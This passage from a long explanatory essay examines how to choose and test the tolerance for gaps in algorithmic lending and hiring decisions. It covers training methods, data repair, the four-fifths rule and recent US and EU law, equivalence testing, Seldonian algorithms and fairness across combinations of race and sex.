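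Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, found no standard method for neural networks in general and no algorithm with a guarantee that covers the full problem. Existing proofs assume smoother or simpler functions than common networks have. Kliachkin and colleagues constrain the groups' average losses instead of their approval rates, because losses change continuously. A small difference in average loss means the model fits both groups about equally well, but it can still approve one of them much more often.

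### Repairing the data

A developer can also change the training data instead of the training program. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, propose a repair that makes the groups' data look alike. The repair requires numerical features and each person's group, and its extent is set by a number r, from 0 for no change to 1 for full repair.

1. For each feature, find each person's rank within their own group.
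2. For each rank, find the median of the groups' values. With two groups, this is the midpoint.
3. Replace each person's value with (1 − r) × the original value + r × the median for their rank.
4. Train any model on the new data.

In the paper's example, women average 550 on a test with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman who scores 750 and a man who scores 500 are each two standard deviations above their group's average. Full repair gives each of them 625. Half repair gives the woman 687.5 and the man 562.5.

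People keep their order within their group at every level of repair. After full repair, a feature has the same distribution in both groups, so nobody can tell a person's group from that feature alone. But the proof covers only one feature at a time, and a combination of features can still reveal the group. For example, if high earners have large debts in one group and small debts in the other, income and debt can each have the same distribution in both groups after repair, yet together still show which group a person belongs to. Feldman and colleagues also describe a version that moves people through the ranked values instead of along the scale. It can reverse the order of two people in the same group, and its effect on fairness is conjectured but not proved.

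Setting the repair level r to 0.5 halves the distance between the groups' test scores at each rank, but the effect on approval rates depends on the model, so r is not a tolerance. Feldman and colleagues trained models at eleven repair levels from 0 to 1 and measured the impact ratio each time. Some models trained on partly repaired data favoured the group that had been behind.

The loss of useful information also varied greatly. The measure was the share of correct predictions among people with each outcome, averaged across the outcomes. Full repair reduced this average from about 74% to 72% on the Adult data, but from 72% to 50% on German credit records, which is no better than tossing a coin.

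Repair also raises the same legal question as separate cut-offs. To repair a new applicant's test score, the lender has to know the applicant's group, and the man's 500 becomes 625 only because he is a man. The repair step therefore uses his sex, even though the model never does.

*Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) changes the weights of the training records instead of their contents. Boosting trains simple models one after another, each time increasing the weight of people whom earlier models got wrong. The method adjusts these weights only as much as needed to keep the difference between the groups' total weights at or below ε. For equal opportunity, it applies this limit only to the weights of people with a positive outcome. The difference in weights that ε limits is again a surrogate for the gap in decisions.

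### Choosing a method

Which method to use depends mostly on what the developer can see and change.

| Situation | Method to try first | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate scores exist, and the rule may use group membership | Separate cut-offs after training | Treats people differently by group |
| The developer can reweight the records but not change the training program | Reductions approach | Random decisions, or many trial runs |
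| The developer controls the training of a linear model | SearchFair | Several training runs, and possibly a useless model |
| The developer controls the training of a neural network | A steep, bounded surrogate with a firm limit | No general guarantee |
| The developer can change only the data | Partial repair | Needs each new applicant's group, and no set gap |

The linear surrogate is not in the table because it is a poor choice when the size of the gap matters. It is fast, easy to add to existing software, and can work well with simple models. But the developer still has to count the approvals and often has to retrain. SearchFair does this checking and retraining more systematically.

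The criterion also determines which records the developer needs. Statistical parity compares decisions, so its constraint can include people whose outcomes are unknown. The two methods from 2026 that require enough positive predictions for a chosen group take the constraint's data from a separate sample, which may be unlabelled, so a bank could include applicants it refused. Equal opportunity compares approval rates among people who would repay, and the bank doesn't know which refused applicants would have. If it trains on just the borrowers it approved, even a perfectly enforced constraint will equalise rates only among people who passed the old rule.

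All of these methods need group labels at some stage. Agarwal and colleagues left open the problem of training without them. A developer with no labels can't measure the gap either, so the first step is to collect labels for at least a sample of applicants.

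## Setting the size of the tolerance

Every method for finding or training a rule under a relaxed constraint requires someone to choose a tolerance first, and authors often give no reason for their choice. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) proposes that a risk tool minimise the loss from its errors while keeping the false negative rates of any two groups within a tolerance τ of each other. The paper gives 5 percent as an example.

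They offer two arguments for having a tolerance at all. It ensures that some rule can satisfy the constraint, and it lets the total number of errors fall. Neither argument justifies choosing 5 percent over 2 or 10. Some rule satisfies the constraint even at zero, because a court that labels everybody high risk misses no reoffenders in any group. (This would even be the best rule under the formula that Wu and colleagues print, which counts only false negatives. The formula needs to include the false positives that they discuss in the text.) Raising τ either lets the total number of errors fall further or leaves it unchanged, so the second argument alone would favour having no limit.

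Wu and colleagues also apply the 5 percent to different things, first to the gap in predicted reoffending and later to the gap in how often a lender wrongly refuses people. They recognize the main danger, which is that designers usually know which group will end up behind, so a lender that allows 5 percent may be choosing to leave Black applicants at a disadvantage. A general figure of 5 percent also can't meet their own standard that a fairness requirement should fit the history of the particular problem. They argue, for example, that a Southern college that excluded Black students until the 1970s would need a different model from a historically Black college.

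A real justification for a tolerance should lead to a different number when the facts are different. Four possible justifications are legal convention, comparison with other available rules, what must be given up for further equality, and public opinion.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold in the field, 0.8, began as a compromise. In 1971 California's Fair Employment Practice Commission asked a panel of experts to help it write guidelines on employment tests. According to Dan Biddle's handbook *Adverse Impact and Test Validation*, the panel wanted a check that officials could do without statistics. Some members favoured 70% and others 90%, so the panel settled on 80%.

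In 1978, four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), set a four-fifths threshold in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines divide each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact and generally do not treat a higher ratio that way.

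The guidelines list exceptions to the 0.8 threshold in both directions. A ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the difference is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged some people from applying. A ratio below 0.8 may not count if it is based on only a few applicants.

Even clear evidence of adverse impact doesn't settle whether an employer broke the law. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps of a case:

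1. The person who complains shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the person who complains can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an alternative with less disparate impact.

The ratio matters only at the first step of a disparate-impact case, so an employer with a ratio of 0.6 can still win at the second step, and one with a ratio of 0.85 can still lose at the third. The four-fifths rule was never binding law. The EEOC says Title VII lets it issue binding rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting.

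In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled that a favorable ratio in final promotions did not excuse a disparity in an earlier test. Connecticut used a written test to decide which employees could be considered for promotion. About 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of Black candidates and 14% of white candidates overall, and argued that this made up for the disparity. The court disagreed because the Black candidates who had failed the test still could not be considered for promotion.

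Computer scientists turned this rule of thumb into a definition. Feldman and colleagues say that data show disparate impact if the ratio is 0.8 or less. Wu and colleagues repeat the definition but call the 0.8 a tunable parameter that depends on the designer's needs. In *The Four-Fifths Rule Is Not Disparate Impact* (2022), Elizabeth Anne Watkins, Michael McKenna and Jiahao Chen object that the field took one part of the legal test, dropped the employer's justification and the search for alternatives, and still called the result disparate impact. They also found the rule built into popular fairness software, where a developer can easily mistake a ratio of 0.81 for legal clearance.

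Their criticism seems right. Another reason not to borrow 0.8 is that the agencies used it to decide which employers to look at more closely. A good threshold for that depends on how many investigators an agency has and how often they would waste time on false alarms. Neither fact helps determine how much inequality between applicants is acceptable. The guidelines also cover employment, so they gave lenders no reason to aim for 0.8.

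### American law in late 2026

The rule is losing official support even as a convention. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to use disparate-impact liability as little as the law allows. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money. The Federal Trade Commission has also given up such cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the Education Department followed in July 2026 and now counts a school policy as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional.

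In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice inside the Justice Department, concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. In its view, disparate impact is only a way of detecting hidden intent, and guidelines that hold employers liable for unequal results push them to hire by race. The office cites the Supreme Court's 1989 warning that employers who face liability based on raw statistics may see quotas as their only practical option.

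This worry has some force against a fixed ratio. Suppose an employer hires 50 of 100 male applicants and 39 of 100 female applicants. The ratio of hiring rates is 0.78, and hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.8. Doing so is much easier than finding out whether the selection test measures anything useful. The worry has less force against the rest of the doctrine, because an employer could keep a test that predicts performance well, whatever the ratio, unless an alternative was available.

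The EEOC plans to withdraw the guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. On that timetable, the four-fifths rule would still be formally in place in December 2026, though the agency best known for it no longer defends it. The EEOC says its withdrawal would not affect how other agencies interpret the guidelines.

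A separate proposal would end the duty to keep records that allow analysis by race, sex and ethnicity. It may matter more in practice, because an employer without such records can't calculate any ratio, whatever the minimum is.

Title VII has not changed. As National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out, the opinion leaves private claims and state-law claims in place. The Supreme Court may make larger changes, since it has agreed to review the role of disparate-impact evidence in a dispute about school admissions. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* says the case could affect employment law.

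A growing number of states and cities, by contrast, require bias audits of automated hiring tools or apply their own disparate-impact standards, according to National Law Review. Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must then publish a summary. The law sets no minimum ratio and leaves applicants, journalists and courts to decide what is too low. An employer can therefore publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

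### European law without a number

EU law has never set a general figure for the tolerance. Its directives forbid indirect discrimination, which happens when a neutral-looking rule puts one group at a "particular disadvantage", unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The EU's newer AI Act doesn't set a figure either. Bambauer and Zarsky note that it demands accuracy, privacy and protection against bias over 144 pages, but sets no minimum requirements and doesn't rank these goals by priority.

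In *Seymour-Smith*, judges considered how long a gap had lasted as well as its size. Britain allowed only employees with two years' service to claim unfair dismissal, and in 1985 about 77% of men and 69% of women met the condition. The ratio of 0.89 would pass the American rule of thumb. In 1999 the European Court of Justice said these figures did not, on their face, show a considerably smaller share of women, but that a smaller gap could be evidence of discrimination if it persisted for many years. A majority of the British judges who applied this ruling decided that the gap had lasted long enough to count, but the court accepted the government's justification for the rule.

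Unlike a fixed ratio, this approach considers how long a gap lasts. A nine-point gap that lasts for years is harder to attribute to chance and affects more people. But the approach also creates uncertainty. An employer with a ratio of 0.89 couldn't have known in advance how the case would go, and a developer can't use "considerably smaller" as a constraint when training a model.

### Looking for a better rule instead

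The third step of an American case suggests a way to set the tolerance without choosing a number. A court can ask whether another rule would serve the employer's purpose with a smaller gap, instead of asking whether a gap of ten points is too large. The permitted gap is then whatever remains under the best alternative. It also changes with the facts, as a good justification should, because better data or software will make it smaller.

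The difficulty is in the words that describe the employer's purpose. Hardly any alternative is exactly as accurate as the original, so people usually ask for one that is "about as accurate". That phrase contains a second tolerance, for lost accuracy, and it has a large effect on the first. The second lender from the earlier examples makes the right decision about 71.25% of its applicants with a single cut-off. If it may lose up to a points of accuracy, and may use separate cut-offs, the smallest gap it can reach is

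25 − √(500a) percentage points.

| Accuracy the lender may lose | Smallest gap in approval rates |
|---|---|
| None | 25 points |
| 0.1 points | 17.9 points |
| 0.25 points | 13.8 points |
| 0.5 points | 9.2 points |
| 1 point | 2.6 points |
| 1.25 points | none |

Many people would call a model that is right 70.25% of the time about as accurate as one that is right 71.25% of the time. By that standard, the lender has to close nine-tenths of its gap, but if the alternative has to be exactly as accurate, the lender doesn't have to close any of it. These figures depend on this lender's evenly spread scores. Still, the first changes reduce accuracy only slightly wherever many people score near the cut-off, so a dispute about what counts as "about as accurate" is also a dispute about how large the gap may be.

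The Office of Legal Counsel reads the statute strictly. In its view, an alternative must be "equally effective", and the complainant must prove with specific evidence that one exists. It also holds that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance. That last position is hard to reconcile with the statute, which penalises an employer for refusing to adopt an alternative whose distinguishing feature is that it narrows a gap.

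In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas show that a purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory alternative is problematic, because people who already know the outcomes can nearly always find one. The first bank, for example, approved 100 people in group A, 10 of whom default, and 50 in group B. Somebody who knew who would repay could refuse those 10 defaulters and approve 40 of the 90 creditworthy people whom the bank refused in group B. Both groups would then have an approval rate of 45%, and the bank would make 50 fewer mistakes. But nobody could have picked out those people in advance, so it seems wrong to blame the bank for not doing so.

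A fair comparison therefore has to use people whose outcomes weren't used to build the alternative. A firm still choosing a model can't know exactly how each candidate model will perform on such people. Laufer and colleagues conclude that the definition can't be purely quantitative and has to rest partly on whether the firm's search was reasonable.

Laufer and colleagues also find limits on the search. Some combinations of accuracy and equality are impossible for any model. If two groups' base rates differ by 20 points and a model is wrong about only 5% of each group, each group's approval rate must be within 5 points of its base rate, so the gap between approval rates can't fall below 10 points. Finding the model with the smallest gap at a given accuracy is also NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. But they give evidence that a firm can still search effectively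 if it accepts a near-best answer, so the difficulty of finding the best model doesn't excuse a firm from looking for a better one.

The claimant has a harder task, because claimants rarely have the firm's data or the money to train a large model. Sarah Cen and colleagues proposed a way round this in 2025. The claimant trains as few as seven small models and measures how they trade off performance against equal rates of positive predictions. The claimant then uses a formula to predict the trade-off for a model as large as the contested one. According to Wilms and Heitz, this requires test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and of how much data the firm used to train it. If the contested model falls well short of the predicted trade-off, a less discriminatory alternative probably exists.

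Such a prediction shows that a better model is possible without producing one. A court that follows the Office of Legal Counsel might not accept the prediction, since the claimant still couldn't point to an available practice. The method also measures performance by a statistical loss, and two models with the same loss can earn a lender different profits.

Wilms and Heitz add that searches within one family of models can't settle whether an alternative exists, because a different family might contain one. Their frontier covers every possible rule, so a system on it has no better alternative based on the same information. Even a system below the frontier may have no lawful alternative, because the rules on the frontier usually need a separate cut-off for each group.

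Comparison is most useful for finding gaps that a firm could narrow without giving anything up. No argument about tolerances can justify leaving such a gap as it is. Once the firm has made all the improvements of this kind, narrowing the gap further involves some loss, and someone has to decide how much loss is acceptable.

### What a smaller gap is worth

An economist would say that the lender should keep closing the gap until closing another point would cost more than it is worth. For the second lender, closing the next point costs 1 − ε/25 units of profit when the gap is ε, as calculated earlier. If closing a point is worth 0.2 units, this lender should stop at a gap of 20 points.

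The calculation may be more useful in reverse. A regulator that allows this lender a gap of 10 points has in effect decided that closing another point isn't worth 0.6 units. Even if it didn't think of the tolerance that way, it can now ask whether it agrees. It can also check whether its decisions are consistent. Suppose another lender with the same gap would lose 3 units by closing one more point. Under a uniform tolerance, the same reduction in the gap then loses the second lender five times as much. A regulator that wanted the largest total reduction for a given total loss would set the tolerances so that closing one more point would lose each lender the same amount, and would let their gaps differ. Applicants to the second lender would then face a larger gap because that lender loses more by closing it, and they may not find this a good reason.

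The answer also depends on whether closing each point of the gap is worth the same. Each point affects 10 out of every 1,000 applicants in group B, so someone who only counts people will value every point equally. Others may think that a large gap does extra harm, for example by convincing people in group B that applying is pointless. The value of closing a point then falls as the gap shrinks. If that value is 0.06 units times the remaining gap in points, the lender should stop at 10 points. If it is 0.12 units times the gap, the lender should stop at 6.25. In either case the lender should never close the gap completely, because closing the last fraction of a point adds almost no value, at nearly the full cost per point. The case for any tolerance therefore rests partly on the claim that small gaps matter less than proportionately, which people who propose tolerances rarely defend.

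This method depends on facts in the right way, but someone has to decide how much closing a point is worth. The lender shouldn't decide, because closing the gap reduces its profit, and it would choose to keep the full 25 points. For each point it closes, the lender also refuses about five people in group A whom it would otherwise have approved, and the frontier leaves out their loss because it isn't part of the lender's profit. Bambauer and Zarsky quote the criminologist Richard Berk, who thinks that statisticians can document such trade-offs but that stakeholders must balance them through legal and legislative procedures.

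### Asking the public

Researchers have measured how much people would give up for equality, mostly outside the study of algorithms. In 1996 Peter Ubel and colleagues published an experiment about screening for colon cancer on a fixed budget. A cheap test could reach everyone and save 1,000 lives, while a better test could reach only half the people but save 1,100. They asked 568 prospective jurors, 74 medical ethicists and 73 experts in medical decision making which test to offer. Of the jurors, 56% chose the cheap test, as did 53% of the ethicists and 41% of the experts.

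More than half of the jurors would therefore have given up 100 lives, about 9% of the total, for equal access. That is a larger share than the 5.9% of its profit that the second lender would lose through full parity, and lives matter more than profit. But the jurors were choosing between testing everyone and testing only half. Someone who would give up 9% to avoid leaving out half might give up nothing to narrow a gap from ten points to five, so we can't use the result to decide how large a gap to tolerate.

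In *The Distributional Preferences of an Elite* (2015), Raymond Fisman and colleagues measured the trade-off between equality and the total payout. They had people divide real money between themselves and a stranger, and varied how much the stranger gained for each dollar given up. People who care mainly about the total give more as the stranger's gain per dollar rises, while those who care mainly about equality give less, to keep the two amounts close. A broad sample of Americans split about evenly between the two types, but among students at Yale Law School, those who favoured the total outnumbered the others by about four to one.

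This result matters for tolerances because graduates of such schools often become the officials and judges who set them. If these graduates care less about equality than the public does, an expert panel might choose a larger tolerance than the people affected by it would. But the experiment involved small sums and two individuals, and people may think differently when the decision concerns loans and social groups.

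Galen Harrison and colleagues studied algorithmic decisions more directly in a 2020 experiment with 502 online workers. Each participant compared two models for granting bail. One made a property equal across racial groups and let a second property differ, and the other did the reverse. Participants tended to prefer equal false positive rates to equal accuracy. No preference was overwhelming, and for each pair of properties, sizeable minorities strongly favoured each side. Because the experiment tested which property to equalise, it gives no figure for how unequal the other may be.

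A survey could help set a tolerance by asking about closing the gap one point at a time. For the second lender at a gap of 10 points, it would describe the ten decisions that would change if the gap closed by another point, state how much profit the lender would lose, and ask whether the lender should make the change. It would then repeat the question at 9 points, 8 points and so on, and report each group's answers separately. Respondents would probably still disagree, and a majority could vote for a gap that a minority has to bear. Survey results can inform the choice of tolerance, but someone accountable for that choice still has to make it.

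### Fair enough

Legislators have mostly avoided deciding how large the tolerance should be. Bambauer and Zarsky explain this with Philip Tetlock's idea of a taboo trade-off, an exchange between values that outrages people once someone states it openly. A politician gains little by announcing that a ten-point gap is acceptable, so lawmakers promise accuracy, privacy and freedom from bias all at once, and later criticise companies for whichever fell short.

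The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights criticises an online lender for charging graduates of a historically Black university more. The evidence came from three fictional applicants who were identical except that one had attended Howard University, one New Mexico State University and one New York University. The Blueprint doesn't state what difference in price would have been acceptable, or how much accuracy the lender should have given up to avoid a difference, so a lender that wanted to comply would not know what limit to meet.

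Until lawmakers set priorities, Bambauer and Zarsky would have regulators apply the "fair enough" standard described earlier, with the condition that a system must not be needlessly bad in any respect. Companies would record the reasons for their choices, and regulators could shield some companies from legal risk in return for openness, much as Utah does in its "learning lab" for AI. Bambauer and Zarsky also want critics to compare an algorithm with the human decisions it replaces. They cite research on bail in which risk scores reduced jailing for every racial group.

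This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that companies can't know the rules in advance. The comparison with human decisions also matters, because rejecting a rule with a ten-point gap does harm if loan officers would leave a gap of twenty. But that is a reason to use the rule, not to stop at ten points if the gap could be cut to nine with little loss.

In a 2023 report that Bambauer and Zarsky discuss, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of AI companies, argued that process requirements let companies comply superficially, and it called for bright-line rules instead. Bambauer and Zarsky share the doubts about process, but reply that a bright line is only as good as the ranking of values behind it, and that the public hasn't agreed on a ranking. This is true of most decision rules, but their own standard is also open to the criticism that companies can comply superficially.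 They warn that vague rules may become a box-ticking exercise in which companies can declare almost anything fair, yet a company that wrote a thoughtful memo defending its existing gap would seem to pass their test.

Their exception for needless faults doesn't prevent this. They count a fault as needless if the company could correct it "without significantly degrading other forms of fairness", and they treat accuracy as one of those forms. The second lender could keep its gap and call the 1.25-point loss of accuracy from full parity significant, or close the gap and call the loss minor. Both choices would be fair enough under the standard, so a regulator can use it to decide whom not to blame, but it doesn't help anyone choose a tolerance.

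The records that Bambauer and Zarsky recommend would be more useful if they had to include the cost of a smaller tolerance. A lender that keeps a ten-point gap could state how much it would lose by narrowing the gap by one point, how many people in each group would get a different decision, and which alternatives it tried. The lender would still choose its own tolerance until a legislature or regulator set one. But applicants in group B could see how much money the lender had declined to give up to narrow the gap, and could argue that it should have given up more.

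## Testing whether a system stays within its tolerance

A lender that has announced a tolerance still has to show that it stays within it. The tolerance covers all current and future applicants, but the lender can examine only a sample of decisions. Suppose it allows a gap of five percentage points between approval rates, checks 200 applicants from each group, and finds rates of 50% for group A and 43% for group B. The true gap may exceed five points, or the sample may happen to include more refused applicants from group B than usual.

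### Tolerance and sampling error

The tolerance ε limits the real gap, whereas an allowance for sampling error covers the difference between a sample and the population it comes from. For two groups of n people with approval rates near 50%, the measured gap typically misses the true gap by about

√(0.5/n),

which statisticians call its standard error. In about 95% of samples, the measured gap lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. With 200 people per group, the standard error is 5 points, so the 95% interval extends about 10 points either side of the measured gap. An interval of ±2 points needs about 4,800 people per group, or 24 times as many.

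Applying the tolerance directly to the sample ignores sampling error. With 200 people per group and a tolerance of five points, a lender with no real gap would fail about 32% of the time, and one with a real gap of 10 points would pass about 16% of the time.

Raising the tolerance to allow for sampling error makes the test too lenient as the sample grows. Suppose a regulator sets the limit at 15 points, five for real inequality and ten for sampling error. A few years later, the lender has records of 20,000 people per group. Sampling error has fallen to about ±1 point, but the limit is still 15, so the lender can keep a real gap of 13 points and pass. The reductions approach to training can lead to this mistake because it adds the two allowances together.

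Ratios are especially unreliable when few people get a positive decision. Suppose an employer's true hiring rate is 10% for both groups, and 100 people from each apply. It would not be unusual for the employer to hire ten people from one group and seven from the other, which gives a ratio of 0.7. By chance alone, the hiring rate of a group chosen in advance would be less than four-fifths of the other group's about 30% of the time, and this would happen to one of the two groups nearly 60% of the time.

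### Showing that a gap is small

Many auditors test whether the gap differs significantly from zero, and pass the system if it doesn't. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, point out that this test can't provide positive evidence of fairness. If the lender finds a gap of 8 points among 200 people per group, the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 18 points. The gap is not significantly different from zero, but the true gap could easily be 15 points. A large sample causes the opposite problem, because even a trivial gap becomes significant.

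One recommended method is an equivalence test, which Donald Schuirmann introduced in drug regulation in 1987 to show that two medicines act alike. The test starts by assuming that the fairness gap is at least the tolerance ε, and the lender passes only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption.

1. Before looking at the data, choose ε and α, the acceptable risk of passing a lender whose gap is ε or more.
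2. Calculate the (1 − 2α) confidence interval for the gap. If α is 5%, this is the 90% interval.
3. Pass the lender if the whole interval lies between −ε and ε.
4. Fail it if the whole interval lies outside that range. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information", and the lender has to collect more data.

The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the procedure tests each limit separately at a 5% risk, and the true gap can't be beyond both limits at once. With a tolerance of five points and approval rates near 50%, the two kinds of test often disagree:

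| People per group | Measured gap | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero (5% level)? | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 points | −6.2 to 10.2 | No | Insufficient information |
| 200 | 8 points | −0.2 to 16.2 | No | Insufficient information |
| 2,000 | 2 points | −0.6 to 4.6 | No | Pass |
| 2,000 | 8 points | 5.4 to 10.6 | Yes | Fail |
| 20,000 | 2 points | 1.2 to 2.8 | Yes | Pass |

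The lender needs a larger sample the closer its true gap is to the five-point limit. For an 80% chance of passing, it needs about 3,400 people per group if the true gap is 2 points and about 31,000 if it is 4. If the true gap is exactly 5 points, the lender passes only about 5% of the time, however many people it tests. A profit-maximising rule uses its whole tolerance, so it would almost never pass. To pass reliably, the lender has to aim for a gap well below the limit.

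The same test works on the logarithm of a ratio, where a minimum ratio of 0.8 becomes a range from −0.223 to 0.223. With hiring rates around 10%, an employer would need about 980 people per group to pass, even if the two groups' rates in the sample were identical.

The auditor also has to calculate the interval correctly. Insurance auditors usually compare prices with a regression, which estimates the gap between groups after adjusting for legitimate risk factors. The standard formula for the estimate's sampling error assumes that prices vary randomly, but a pricing algorithm quotes the same customer the same price every time. Huang and Hooker derived a formula for this case and applied it to published quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois. Its standard errors differed from the usual ones by a factor of up to 2.6, in both directions. Every insurer failed, with quotes $34 to $158 a year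 higher in zip codes with mostly minority residents than in white zip codes with comparable risk. All the quotes were for one imaginary driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher, so Huang and Hooker offer the results as an illustration of the method and don't accuse any insurer.

### Who has to prove what

An equivalence test requires the lender to show that its gap is small enough, while other tests require a critic to show that it is too large. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, call the first approach pessimistic and the second optimistic. *Testing Group Fairness via Optimal Transport Projections* (2021) and *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) both describe optimistic tests, which assume that the gap is within ε until the data show otherwise. This suits a regulator who is about to make an accusation, but it favours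 a lender with few records, because a small sample rarely provides enough evidence to reject that assumption.

In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) developed one optimistic test for formal accusations and more sensitive tests for early warnings. They applied them to the COMPAS records of 2,174 Black and white defendants with high-risk scores. In this group, Black defendants reoffended more often than white defendants, and the formal test put the gap at 2.51 points or more with 90% confidence. An auditor could therefore certify that the gap exceeds a tolerance of one point, but not that it exceeds three. Showing that the gap is within three points would require an upper limit on it, and this result gives only a lower limit.

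The early-warning tests catch more violations than the formal test but raise more false alarms. Tang and colleagues simulated audits of 26 groups with about 40 people each, and corrected for the number of groups. Without a correction, 26 independent tests with a 5% risk each would wrongly flag at least one group about 74% of the time. When every group was exactly at the limit, the formal test flagged at least one group in 5% of the audits, and the most sensitive warning test in 90%. When every group's disparity was nearly twice the limit, the formal test caught 12% of the groups and the warning test 46%. A regulator could reasonably use the warning test to decide where to collect more data, but not to impose fines.

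### Building the uncertainty into training

A developer can also make the test part of training. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed what they call Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The developer chooses ε and also δ, the largest acceptable probability of ending up with a model that exceeds ε. If a(D) is the model that algorithm a produces from data D, the requirement is

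P(gap of a(D) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

The algorithm meets it as follows:

1. It divides the records into two parts.
2. It uses the first part to find an accurate model that seems likely to pass the test in the next step.
3. It uses the second part to calculate an upper limit for the model's true gap, with confidence 1 − δ.
4. It returns the model if the upper limit is no more than ε. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

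The test requires records that were not used to choose the model, because a model chosen for its small gap on some people will usually have a larger gap on others. For the same reason, the test's guarantee no longer holds if a developer keeps testing new models on the same records until one passes.

A δ of 5% means that if many developers ran the algorithm, each with their own sample from the same population, at most 5% of them would get a model whose gap exceeds ε. It doesn't mean that the model treats 5% of people unfairly.

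Thomas and colleagues tried this on data from 43,303 students in Brazil, predicting their university grades from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with a probability of about 95%. A second experiment predicted whether students would average above 3.0, and the Seldonian methods reliably enforced all five fairness definitions tested. Two other software packages, one for the reductions approach and one for the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues, each violated at least one definition.

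The main drawback is the amount of data needed. Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit that holds for any distribution of outcomes, but needs about 18,400 people per group for an interval of ±2 points, compared with 4,800 for the usual approximation. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) concludes that strict Seldonian algorithms tend to need too much data to be practical, and favours "quasi-Seldonian" ones, which use approximations and so keep the risk only roughly below δ. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) instead trains models to minimise a statistical bound on their errors and disparities. On five datasets, the bounds were tight in all but one case.

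*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to organisations that process data for others to use. The method trains a second model, called an adversary, to predict people's group from the processed data. If the best possible adversary can't produce a gap above ε, neither can any model later built on that data. Six rival methods either exceeded the limit at least 10% of the time or predicted less well. However, the guarantee assumes a perfect adversary, which training only approximates.

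*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the models it returns but can't regulate a model that someone else trained. A bank that buys its model can still run the third step as an audit, provided the seller didn't use the audit records to build the model.

### Combinations of race and sex

A rule can treat each race and each sex equally while treating their combinations as differently as possible. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a rule that accepts only Black men and white women:

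| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A system can show no gap when tested by race or by sex and still have a 100-point gap between Black men and Black women. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) found substantial unfairness between subgroups on real data when they constrained models for each attribute separately.

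This problem has also come up in court. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" while discussing *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*. General Motors hired no Black women before 1964, and all those hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a later layoff based on seniority. Five Black women sued. The court let them claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both", and found no sex discrimination because the company had hired white women before 1964.

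Stewart (2022) gives an example for equalized odds in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment*. A tool scores eight people, two from each combination of race and sex, and one person in each pair will reoffend. It predicts perfectly for Black men and white women, and gives Black women and white men a score of 0.5. Both for people who reoffend and for people who don't, the average error is 25% for each race and each sex, but either zero or 50% for each combination. Since a gap of zero satisfies any tolerance, a system can stay within its tolerance for each attribute and still exceed it for their combinations. A lender that keeps within five points by race and within five points by sex may have a gap of 50 points between Black women and white women.

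Stewart proves that exact fairness for every combination implies exact fairness for each attribute, and the same reasoning applies to tolerances. The approval rate for women is an average of the rates for Black women and white women, and an average can't lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it. If the approval rates for all four combinations are within five points of each other, so are the rates for the two races and the rates for the two sexes.

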